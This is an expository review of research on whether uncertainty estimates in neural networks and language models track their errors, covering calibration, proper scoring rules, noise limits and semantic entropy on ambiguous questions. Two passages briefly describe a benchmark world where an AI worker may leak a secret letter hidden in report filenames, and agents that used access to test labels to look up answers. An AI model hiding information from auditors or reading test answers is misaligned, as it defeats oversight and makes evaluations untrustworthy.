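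Van Katwyk and Bergen found a larger drop in accuracy on the same dataset. When they combined a Gaussian variance loss with 50 dropout runs, the mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.057 for the same depth model without any uncertainty estimate. About 97% of the true values fell within the predicted intervals, but the uncertainty was poorly calibrated overall. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the variance loss, because the more accurate model used loss functions designed for depth. They also used the 2017 method as a baseline for their own method, which came close to the accuracy of the model without uncertainty.

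Jordahn and colleagues dispute how common the training failure is. They tested several versions of the variance loss on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data, and the predictions were about as accurate as those of ordinary networks. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training too early, when the combined loss on validation data was lowest but the predictions were still improving.

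Kendall and Gal found a serious problem with the size of the variances. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, including the noise. The residuals then approach zero, and minimizing the loss drives the variances towards zero too, which makes the network extremely overconfident on new data. But the variances often still ranked predictions correctly by error, and multiplying them all by a single constant, fitted on data outside the training set, corrected their scale.

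A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked whether the prediction and its variance should come from separate networks. Jordahn and colleagues propose a method between that and training one network to do both. They first train a network only to make predictions, then freeze it and use held-out data to fit simple variance estimates to its internal layers. The variance therefore reflects errors on examples the network was not trained on. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough for this method to outperform the networks that learned both together.

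They also applied the method to two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules. For each test, they took another 20,000 molecules, fitted the variance on half of them and evaluated it on the rest. As they removed the most uncertain predictions, the average error fell almost as fast as it would have in the best possible order. This is stronger evidence than the 2017 curves that uncertainty ranks predictions by error, because it includes the ideal for comparison. But the molecules used to fit and test the variance came from the same dataset, so the variance was fitted to the same kind of errors it had to predict.

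## The inherent-noise argument for why uncertainty should follow error

Kendall and Gal's rejection curves show that uncertain predictions were less accurate on a few datasets, but they give no reason to expect the same elsewhere. The inherent-noise argument offers one:

1. Some inputs do not determine their label.
2. On such inputs, every predictor is wrong at least as often as the noise makes unavoidable.
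3. A model trained with a proper scoring rule gets the lowest loss by reporting the true probabilities, and so by reporting how noisy each input is.
4. The model's uncertainty is therefore high on the inputs where its error is high.

### How noise limits accuracy

Suppose that, of the photographs that look the same to a pet classifier, a share η show cats. The best prediction is the more common animal, and it is wrong for the smaller share, min(η, 1 − η). On a task with two answers, the lowest possible error rate is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

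lowest possible error = average of min(η, 1 − η)

Statisticians call this the Bayes error.

Real networks sometimes choose the less common answer. Suppose a share π of the labels differ from the more common answer, and a network chooses the more common answer with probability p. Its error rate is then

(1 − p)(1 − π) + pπ = π + (1 − p)(1 − 2π)

Since π is at most one half, the last term is never negative, so the error rate cannot fall below π. With p at 0.9, increasing the noise from 0 to 10% raises the error rate from 10% to 18%. But if p is below 0.5, noise lowers the error rate, because some flipped labels match the network's wrong answers.

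Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, proved that the same condition, p above 0.5, makes errors larger on examples with flipped labels. When they corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, errors were larger on average for the images with corrupted labels than for the others.

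### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss for predicted probabilities. It is proper if, when an event has probability p, no reported probability q has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Squared error is strictly proper, since its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest at q = p. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, because its divergence term is zero only when the prediction matches the true distribution.

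Absolute error is not a proper loss. If 60% of the photographs show cats, a network that outputs a probability of 0.6 for "cat" every time has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while one that always outputs 1 has an expected error of 0.40. Training with this loss would therefore favour certainty about an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

### Error equals one minus confidence in a calibrated classifier

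A network does not need the exact probability for every input for its uncertainty to match its error rate. Calibration is enough. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the standard definition. Let c be the confidence in the chosen answer, and let r be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier is calibrated if

E[r − c | c] = 0

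The average of r at confidence c is the accuracy there, so a calibrated classifier has accuracy c and error rate 1 − c at that confidence. Over all inputs, its error rate is one minus its average confidence. Removing the least confident predictions therefore leaves a set that is at least as accurate as the original, and more accurate unless the confidence is the same everywhere.

Noise does not appear in this identity. An answer with a confidence of 0.7 is wrong 30% of the time whether the photograph is blurred or the network was trained on too few examples of that animal. Noise matters to the argument because it varies between inputs, so a well-trained network should be more confident on some inputs than on others.

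Regression has a similar identity. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) explains that in a calibrated model, predictions with a stated variance of u have an expected squared error of u.

A single test set can check these identities when the errors come from noise, because noise affects each label separately. Errors in the model can affect every input at once. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a straight line through the origin with a 95% confidence interval for its slope. If the true slope is outside the interval, the true line is outside the resulting interval at every input except the origin. On any one dataset, the intervals therefore cover the true values at all other inputs or at none of them, even though the method works for 95% of datasets.

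### Whether training produces calibration

Predicting the true probabilities minimizes a proper loss, and those predictions are calibrated. But networks rarely reach that minimum. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that a weaker condition is enough for calibration. Under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as reporting 0.6 wherever the output is 0.7, would lower its expected loss.

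Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.7 to its predictions on a group of inputs where it is right 60% of the time. Its average cross-entropy there is 0.696. A confidence of 0.6 would reduce this to 0.673, so correcting the miscalibration is an easy way to lower the loss. If the network were right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 would minimize the loss.

Simple models may be unable to make such corrections. Błasiok and colleagues describe two equally common classes, one spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 both labels are equally likely, and outside that range the label is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its predicted probabilities rise steadily through the middle region instead of staying at 0.5. They are badly calibrated even though cross-entropy is a proper loss.

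A deep network can in principle learn the correction with a few more layers, so applying it to a well-trained network should bring little improvement. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but do not prove it for real networks. The explanation also fits the history of image classifiers. Earlier networks fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Newer networks train on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same, and they are often well calibrated.

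Nakkiran and colleagues extended the theory to language models. To measure a model's confidence, they sampled many answers to the same question, grouped them by meaning, and took the fraction of answers in the largest group. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which are trained only to predict text with a cross-entropy loss, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

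Calibration was no longer reliable after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when a model reasoned step by step before answering. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward that need not be a proper scoring rule, so step 3 of the argument no longer applies. The theory also requires a model to predict how likely each answer is before it starts to write, which is hard if the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet produced. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning are both common in current AI assistants, so the argument gives less reason to trust their confidence than a base model's.

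### An example with two groups of inputs

Suppose that 80% of the inputs are clear, with labels that are wrong 2% of the time, and that the other 20% are noisy, with labels split 60/40. The best possible classifier chooses the more common answer everywhere and reports a confidence of 0.98 on clear inputs and 0.60 on noisy ones. Its error rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 1.6% + 8% = 9.6%

The noisy group accounts for 8 of the 9.6 percentage points of error, or 83%. Rejecting that group cuts the error rate on the remaining inputs to 2%. The model error is zero throughout, so noise alone produces the link between uncertainty and error.

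Now suppose the classifier gives the less common answer with a confidence of 0.98 on 5% of the clear inputs. It is wrong on 98% of these, so its error rate on clear inputs rises to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%. The table compares the two classifiers. AUROC and PRR are calculated with ties in confidence broken at random.

| Measure | Best possible classifier | Confidently wrong on 5% of clear inputs |
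|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all inputs | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| Error rate after rejecting noisy inputs | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Error rate implied by confidence on the inputs kept | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| PRR | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Rejection still halves the flawed classifier's error rate, so its uncertainty is useful for choosing which predictions to check. But a user who relied on its confidence would expect 2% of the remaining answers to be wrong, when the true figure is more than three times as high.

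Recalibrating the classifier to give a confidence of 0.932 on every clear input would make its confidence match its error rate again, but it would leave the order of the predictions unchanged. The confident mistakes would still be indistinguishable from the other clear inputs. Critics of the argument similarly object that a good score can come from noise and show little about the model's own mistakes.

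The best possible classifier has a PRR of only 0.74. To reach 1, it would have to identify which examples have a label other than the most probable one, and the inputs don't contain that information.

### The limit on predicting individual errors

The limit is stricter in regression, where errors vary in size. Suppose the uncertainty is perfect, so that each error is a random draw from a normal distribution with the predicted standard deviation σ. The error is then σz, where z is a standard normal variable that does not depend on the input. Taking logarithms gives

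log|error| = log σ + log|z|

Let s be the standard deviation of log σ across predictions. It measures how much the uncertainties differ from one another. The variance of log|z| is π²/8, or about 1.234. Since log σ and log|z| are independent, the variance of log|error| is s² + 1.234, and its covariance with log σ is s². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

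correlation = s / √(s² + 1.234)

The last column of the table shows how widely the middle 95% of the uncertainties range, if their logarithms follow a normal distribution.

| s | Correlation with perfect uncertainty | Highest uncertainty divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 2,500 |

Even if the uncertainties differ sevenfold, a perfect uncertainty estimate has a correlation of only 0.41 with the size of the error, because a highly uncertain prediction can still be close to the truth by luck.

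Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, found the same limit by simulation. When they drew errors from normal distributions with a wide range of standard deviations, the rank correlation was about 0.55. It was 0.31 when the largest standard deviation was only three times the smallest, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data. The formula gives 0.27 for that range, which differs slightly because it is a correlation between logarithms rather than ranks.

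Researchers have interpreted similar correlations in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that found correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainty a useful proxy for error. They cite another that found 0.52 and warned against relying on the order of the uncertainties. The correlation alone doesn't justify either conclusion, because the highest achievable value depends on how much the uncertainties vary. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.48 in the study of object detections in a video can't be judged on its own.

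*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) says a perfect rank correlation would need an unlikely oracle, such as an uncertainty proportional to the actual error of each prediction. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the observed rank correlation with a more realistic standard, the average correlation across about a thousand sets of errors simulated from the predicted uncertainties.

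The method was applied to random forests (ensembles of decision trees) that predicted a chemical property of molecules. The observed correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14, while the simulated values were only 0.18 to 0.21. The uncertainties therefore fell clearly short of what was possible, but by much less than they would seem to if compared with a perfect correlation of 1.

Some recent results are much higher. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that predict air pressure on car bodies in place of engineering simulations, and reported rank correlations of roughly 0.55 to 0.73. If the errors were normal, even perfect uncertainties would need an s of about 0.7 to reach the lower value and about 1.2 to reach the higher one, so the uncertainties must have varied widely from place to place. Dropout had a correlation of 0.56 on one body style, although its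 errors were typically more than four times as large as it predicted.

The limit applies to individual predictions and largely disappears for averages. When Rasmussen and colleagues averaged 100 simulated errors at each level of uncertainty, the rank correlation rose from 0.56 to 1.0. The inherent-noise argument therefore supports using uncertainty to estimate how often, or by how much, a group of predictions will be wrong, but gives much less reason to expect it to identify which ones are wrong.

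### How much benchmark error is noise

If noise causes most of a network's errors, uncertainty that reflects only noise can still track error well. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated human labels to estimate how much of the error is due to noise. For each input, it takes the share of labels given to the less common class, then averages these shares over the dataset, following the formula for the lowest possible error.

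They collected several human labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They then reduced the task to two classes, with shirts, coats, dresses and similar items in one and everything else in the other. The lowest possible error was 3.48%. An ordinary network misclassified 3.85% of images when they scored it against labels drawn at random from the human ones. On these figures, noise accounts for about 90% of the network's errors.

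Ishida and colleagues again reduced the task to two classes for CIFAR-10, using a version called CIFAR-10H in which about 50 people had labelled each test image. A Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, had a lower error rate on the original labels than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. They suspected that it had overfitted to the test set, but its error rate was still below the minimum on a fresh set of test images.

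More likely, the two sets of labels have different amounts of noise. The people who made CIFAR-10 found the images by searching for the name of each class, then shrank them. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images, so they were less sure what the images showed. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against the annotators' labels, its error rate equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum. Noise can therefore be the main limit on a network's accuracy or hardly limit it at all, even on the same images, depending on where the labels come from.

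Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, studied two sources of error in such estimates. One is the small number of labels per input. With a single label, the smaller share is always zero, so an ordinary dataset would appear to have no noise. More labels reduce this underestimate. For CIFAR-10H, earlier theory allowed an underestimate of up to 55.7 percentage points, and Ushio and colleagues proved that it is at most 0.276 points. This bound is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error rate for telling animals from other objects.

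The other source is a mismatch between the annotators and the test labels. Ushio and colleagues corrected for it with isotonic calibration, which adjusts the annotators' shares to fit the test labels without reordering the shares. They proved that the estimate approaches the true minimum as the dataset grows, provided the original order is right. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, estimates from the uncorrected shares were far above the plausible minimum, and estimates from the corrected shares were much more plausible.

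Ushio and colleagues also show that calibration alone does not ensure that labels give an accurate estimate of the lowest possible error. If two equally common classes never overlap, that error is zero, but the estimate based on a calibrated labeller who always reports 0.5 would be 50%.

Noise can be larger in tasks that depend on human judgement. Ishida and colleagues estimated the lowest error any predictor could achieve when using reviewers' scores to predict whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would accept a paper. Their estimates were between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This is the noise given only the scores, and a predictor that also read the papers might do better.

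### Testing models against known probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that models report with the true ones in three simulated worlds: scientific peer review, corporate credit risk, and an audit of an AI system that may be leaking a secret. In each world, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of facts, and a short memo describes only some of those facts. Adding up the probabilities of all the situations that would produce the same memo gives the exact probability of each outcome given that memo.

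In the audit, an AI worker files reports under names that contain a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it replaces one letter with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to m letters, and one of them appears at that position. An unaltered identifier would match by accident with probability m/26, so the probability of a leak is 26/(26 + m). This is 0.96 if the memo gives the exact letter and 0.87 if it gives a range of four letters.

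Dai and colleagues created three versions of each world by hiding more of the facts. The table shows the lowest possible error in each.

| World | Least hidden | More hidden | Most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Secret leak | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

In peer review, leaving the paper's novelty out of the predictor's inputs raises the minimum error from 3.4% to 9.1%, although the rule for acceptance is the same. So inherent noise depends on which inputs the predictor has.

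They tested 16 models on the middle version, with 25 example memos and their outcomes in each prompt. Eight were decision models, which return a probability directly, and eight were generative models, which write it as text. They scored each model by its average KL divergence from the true probability, a measure of model error that excludes noise. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds.

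Dai and colleagues varied the number of examples given to Jev, a decision model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative one. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models improved in credit risk. The effect of more examples on Luna varied considerably across worlds and repeated runs.

In the peer-review world, 24.1% of papers are accepted, which gives an entropy of 0.55. The noise that remains after reading the memo is 0.19, so a predictor that ignored the memo and always reported 24.1% would have a divergence of 0.55 − 0.19 = 0.36. Luna did better than this without examples and worse with 50. Even at its best, its model error was about as large as the noise.

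These results show that current models can be far from the true probabilities, but they don't directly test calibration. The predictor that always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated, even though its divergence is 0.36. A model could also score badly because it failed to infer the rule behind the simulated world, yet still be suitably unsure about the outcome. The inherent-noise argument requires calibration and some variation in confidence, which is less than a good score on ProbabilityBench requires. Many of the 16 models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better.

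Another experiment shows that substantial error can remain even when there is little noise. Dai and colleagues compared logistic regression with programs that an AI agent wrote after studying 50 examples. In peer review and credit risk, both methods fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy on the least noisy version of each task. Uncertainty that reflected only noise would have been low there and would have missed most of the avoidable errors.

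Some agents also had access to the test labels, so their programs could look up the answers. One such program, for credit risk, predicted every recorded outcome correctly. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the best possible 97.5%. The lower limit on error in step 2 therefore holds only for labels that the predictor has not seen.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models of the time to estimate real-world quantities as probability distributions. Label noise gives less reason to expect uncertainty to track error on this task, because the uncertainty came mainly from gaps in the models' knowledge of the quantities. Each distribution was about as informative as five samples of real data, and confidence was only weakly related to accuracy for all six models.

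## The case that noise hides the model's own mistakes

Inherent noise raises both test error and a good model's uncertainty, but it doesn't raise model error. A model may be uncertain about a question only because the question has many correct answers, and its uncertainty would then mislead a user looking for the model's own mistakes. Tomov and colleagues use proofs and tests on language models to argue that the common measures of uncertainty are reliable signs of model error only where there is no inherent noise.

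### Semantic entropy

A language model gives a probability to every string of words, but different strings can mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do in answer to a question about the capital of France. Semantic entropy, one of the most widely used measures of a language model's uncertainty, ignores such differences in wording. A program samples several answers to one question and uses a second model to group those that imply each other. It then adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy across the groups. If a model names Paris, in whatever words, with probability 0.8 and Lyon with 0.2, the semantic entropy is 0.50.

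Grouping answers by meaning turns question answering into classification, with one class per meaning, so cross-entropy still divides into noise and model error. Here p is the model's distribution over meanings, which Tomov and colleagues estimated from 30 samples per question, and p* is the true distribution.

### Questions with one correct answer

If a question has only one correct answer, y*, the true distribution gives it a probability of 1 and the noise is zero. Only one term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence remains:

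model error = KL(p*‖p) = −log p(y*)

A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 has a model error of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a model error of 2.30.

High entropy then guarantees a high model error, because a spread-out distribution cannot give any answer a high probability, including the correct one. With K possible answers, a distribution whose largest probability is α has an entropy of at most

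−α log α − (1 − α) log[(1 − α) / (K − 1)]

Setting this expression equal to the observed entropy gives the largest possible α, and the model error is at least −log α. Suppose a model divides its probability among Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia, with an entropy of 1.0. No city can have a probability above 0.55, so the model error is at least 0.60. At an entropy of 0.5, the minimum is only 0.15.

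Low entropy makes a high model error unlikely but can't exclude it, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues limit how often this can happen by using the model's average loss, L. Let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have when entropy is at or below some threshold. A wrong answer given with that much confidence costs at least −log(1 − γ), so a model with a low average loss cannot make many of them. Among the low-entropy answers,

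share with model error at most −log γ ≥ 1 − L / [−log(1 − γ) × share of answers with low entropy]

At an entropy threshold of 0.325, γ is 0.9. If 80% of the answers fall below that threshold and the average loss is 0.2, at least 1 − 0.2 / (2.30 × 0.8), or 89%, of those answers have a model error of 0.11 or less. With an average loss of 1.0, the guaranteed share drops to 46%, and above 1.84 there is no guarantee. So low entropy is reassuring only if the model is already known to perform well on questions of the same kind.

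Similar reasoning applies to ensembles. Disagreement between the members is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their own entropies, so it can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. High disagreement therefore means high entropy, which means high model error, though the lower bound this gives on model error can be loose. In the earlier example of two networks that assign 0.9 and 0.1 to "cat", the disagreement of 0.37 implies a model error of at least 0.13 on a clear photograph, but their average prediction is an even split, which has a model error of 0.69.

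Low disagreement is a good sign only if the ensemble members are accurate. Accurate members put nearly all their probability on the correct answer, so their entropies are close to zero and disagreement nearly equals the entropy of the average prediction. The bound for low entropy then applies to the average prediction.

### Questions with several correct answers

Both guarantees fail when the true distribution can take any shape. In the *Frozen* example, the true shares were 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that predicts exactly these shares has an entropy of 0.63 and no model error. A model that predicts 0.99 for Elsa and 0.01 for Anna has an entropy of 0.06, but its model error is 0.89.

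Tomov and colleagues proved that no better formula can repair this as long as it uses only the model's prediction. For any prediction p over K answers, there are two possible truths, p₁* and p₂*, such that

KL(p₁*‖p) = 0 and KL(p₂*‖p) ≥ log K

If the true distribution equals the prediction, the model error is zero. If the only correct answer is the one with the lowest predicted probability, the model error is at least log K, where K is the number of possible answers, because that probability is at most 1/K. One of the paper's examples is a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Suppose a model gives metformin a probability of 0.5, sulfonylureas 0.3 and DPP-4 inhibitors 0.2. The model error is zero if those are the true shares, but 1.61 if DPP-4 inhibitors are the only correct answer. Every score computed from the prediction alone, including its entropy of 1.03, is the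 same in both cases.

This proves that uncertainty can't identify model error in every possible case, but it doesn't show how often the misleading cases occur. A model would still give a user some information if its predictions were usually close to the truth on ambiguous questions and spread out on questions it can't answer, though experiments would have to determine how much.

An ensemble provides more information than a single prediction, but its disagreement can also be misleading. Suppose three models have to name one essential component of a fire. The first puts all its probability on heat, the second on fuel and the third on oxygen. Each model's entropy is zero, and their disagreement is log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. Their average gives each component one third. If the true shares are also one third each, the average has no model error. With the shares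 that Tomov and colleagues found for this question, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, the model error would be about 0.005. If only one of the three answers were correct, the same ensemble would have a model error of 1.10.

The high disagreement in this example correctly indicates model error in the individual members, since each gives two correct answers a probability of zero and so has infinite model error. Averaging the members removes this error, so the disagreement wrongly suggests that their average has a large model error too.

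The difficulty comes from not knowing how much noise there is. Tomov and colleagues show that if a question is known to have K equally likely correct answers, the prediction determines the model error exactly:

model error = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p(y)

With two such answers, the model error is zero if the model splits its probability evenly between them and 0.51 if it splits it 0.9 / 0.1. High entropy then indicates a small model error, whereas it indicates a large one when only one answer is correct. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart therefore can't tell which of these a high entropy indicates.

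### Datasets with known answer shares

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions whose true answer distributions were known. They took questions from two existing datasets, AmbigQA and *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), and had a language model rephrase them to ask for exactly one answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

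They then counted the English Wikipedia passages that mention each correct answer together with the subject of the question. A second model read each passage and kept only those that state the fact, since a passage may mention Steve Jobs and Apple without stating that Jobs founded the company. They took each answer's share of the remaining passages as its true probability. Dropping questions with an answer that never appeared left 468 questions in MAQA*, the new version of MAQA, and 2,553 in AmbigQA*. The average entropy of the true distributions is 1.11 in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*, so MAQA* is much more ambiguous.

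Wikipedia stands in for the models' training data, which the developers have not published. In theory, a language model trained on enough text would give each answer about as often as it appears in the text. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar shares, with average Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.69 means no overlap. Models also came closer to the true shares on facts that appear more often. But Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

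### How well the estimators ranked model error

The tests covered three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Besides semantic entropy, there were six other estimators:

- Maximum sentence probability is one minus the probability of the single most likely wording.
- SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning.
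- Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's own answers change. Its inventors designed it for ambiguous questions.
- A linear probe and a small neural network predict model error from the model's internal activations just before it answers.
- Ensemble disagreement compares the predictions of the three models.

For comparison, Tomov and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one recorded answer each. The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty estimate also has the higher model error. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for random guessing. The table shows results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, with ensemble disagreement calculated from all three base models.

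| Estimator | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Neural network probe | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The other models followed the same pattern. Across all six, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA* and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA*. The MAQA* results were close to random. On AmbigQA* the estimators lost most of their value, and Tomov and colleagues attribute what remained largely to the many questions there with almost no ambiguity.

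TriviaQA differs from the other two sets in more than its ambiguity, so the comparison between datasets doesn't prove that noise caused the drop. The trend within the ambiguous sets is better evidence. When Tomov and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of their true distributions, the estimators' scores fell steadily as ambiguity rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimators scored below 0.5, meaning that higher uncertainty went with lower model error, as the theory predicts for questions with many equally likely answers.

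The problem was worse in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often have high entropy because they haven't learned the answer and produce arbitrary ones. Larger models assign probabilities closer to the true share of each answer, so more of their remaining entropy is noise. If the trend continues, the uncertainty of today's much larger models should be an even weaker indicator of their model error on ambiguous questions, although nobody has run this test on them.

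### Whether missing variety counts as a mistake

These results depend on a strict definition of model error. Suppose a model always answers "Elsa" when asked for a princess in *Frozen*. Every answer is correct, but Anna's true share is 0.33 and the model never mentions her. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer missing from the samples, which gives this model an error of about 0.9. A model that gives the only correct answer to another question a probability of just 0.4 has about the same error, though a user who only wanted a correct answer would consider the first model perfect and the second unreliable.

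The definition matters most for models tuned to follow instructions. On most questions, including ambiguous ones, these models gave the same answer every time, so their entropy was zero. Under this definition, they had much larger model errors than the base models, but some of that error comes from a lack of variety in their answers rather than a lack of knowledge. Base models didn't repeat themselves like this, and their scores fell just as far, so the definition can't explain the whole result.

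Uncertainty in the Wikipedia counts doesn't seem to explain it either. Tomov and colleagues repeated the analysis for Gemma 3 12B, allowing for error in the estimated shares. Scores fell as they allowed for more error, with semantic entropy's score on MAQA* dropping from 0.55 to 0.50.

### The same facts asked in three ways

A test that accepts any correct answer avoids the objection about variety. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, ran one, and also removed the differences between datasets by asking about the same facts in three ways. They started from 592 MAQA questions, had GPT-5 rewrite them, and had people check and correct the results. This left 539 triplets:

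- The first question in each triplet has one correct answer, such as which football club was the earliest to have won the UEFA Cup, the European Cup and the Cup Winners' Cup.
- The second has several and asks for any one of them, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The third leaves out something essential, such as which club was the first to win "all three of those tournaments". The only response that counts as correct is to ask what the user means or decline to answer.

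The study applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models and calculated the PRR with rejection capped at 75%. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the measures. Sequence probability is the negative log probability of the answer as written. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer. Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that the model writes down when given its own answer.

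| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

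On average, all 16 measures did worse when several answers were correct. Goloburda and colleagues explain the drop with a calculation. If a question has N correct answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, the negative log probability of its chosen answer is log N. If a model is asked for a desert animal and divides its probability equally between four suitable animals, its uncertainty is log 4, or 1.39, and it is never wrong. On a question with one correct answer, a calibrated model whose best guess has a probability of 0.25 has the same uncertainty but is wrong 75% of the time.

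The inherent-noise argument fails here because it depends on noise causing errors. When the test accepts every suitable animal, noise raises the model's uncertainty without making its answers wrong. If the test set instead recorded one label per question, such as "camel", a model that answered "scorpion" would be marked wrong, and its uncertainty would have been a good warning. So the same uncertainty score can predict errors well or badly on the same questions, depending on whether the test set lists one acceptable answer or all of them.

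Unclear questions led to the opposite problem, because the models picked one interpretation and answered with confidence. They almost never asked for clarification. The highest rate was 3.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B, and three of the five models never asked. Their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary questions that they got wrong. The missing information makes the correct answer uncertain, but the models' predicted distributions did not reflect that uncertainty. The size of the drop in PRR depends partly on the marking rule, which counts any definite answer to an unclear question as wrong, even if it matches what most people would have meant.

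Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each model's PRR for two measures and its number of wrong answers out of 539. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions with one correct answer and the second is for questions with several.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611, 0.640 | 0.427, 0.201 | 169, 128 |
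| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605, 0.484 | 0.437, 0.338 | 167, 126 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533, 0.530 | 0.572, 0.400 | 190, 159 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743, 0.237 | 0.764, 0.076 | 62, 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454, 0.252 | 0.855, 0.295 | 28, 44 |

For two of the three smaller models, semantic entropy worked about as well with several correct answers as with one. The average fell mainly because of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, the two most accurate of the five models. This agrees with the finding that noise hides more of the model error in larger versions of Gemma, since a model that has learned more of the correct answers can spread its probability over more of them. But GPT-4.1 made only 28 and 44 mistakes, too few to estimate its PRR precisely.

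Stated confidence fell for every model, and for Llama 3.3 70B it became almost useless. The calculation with log N doesn't explain this, because a model judging its own answer could in principle report high confidence in "scorpion" no matter how many other animals would also be correct. The models were asked for the probability that "your guess is correct", and some of them may have doubted their guess because other answers existed. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so these figures may not apply to the assistants most people now use.

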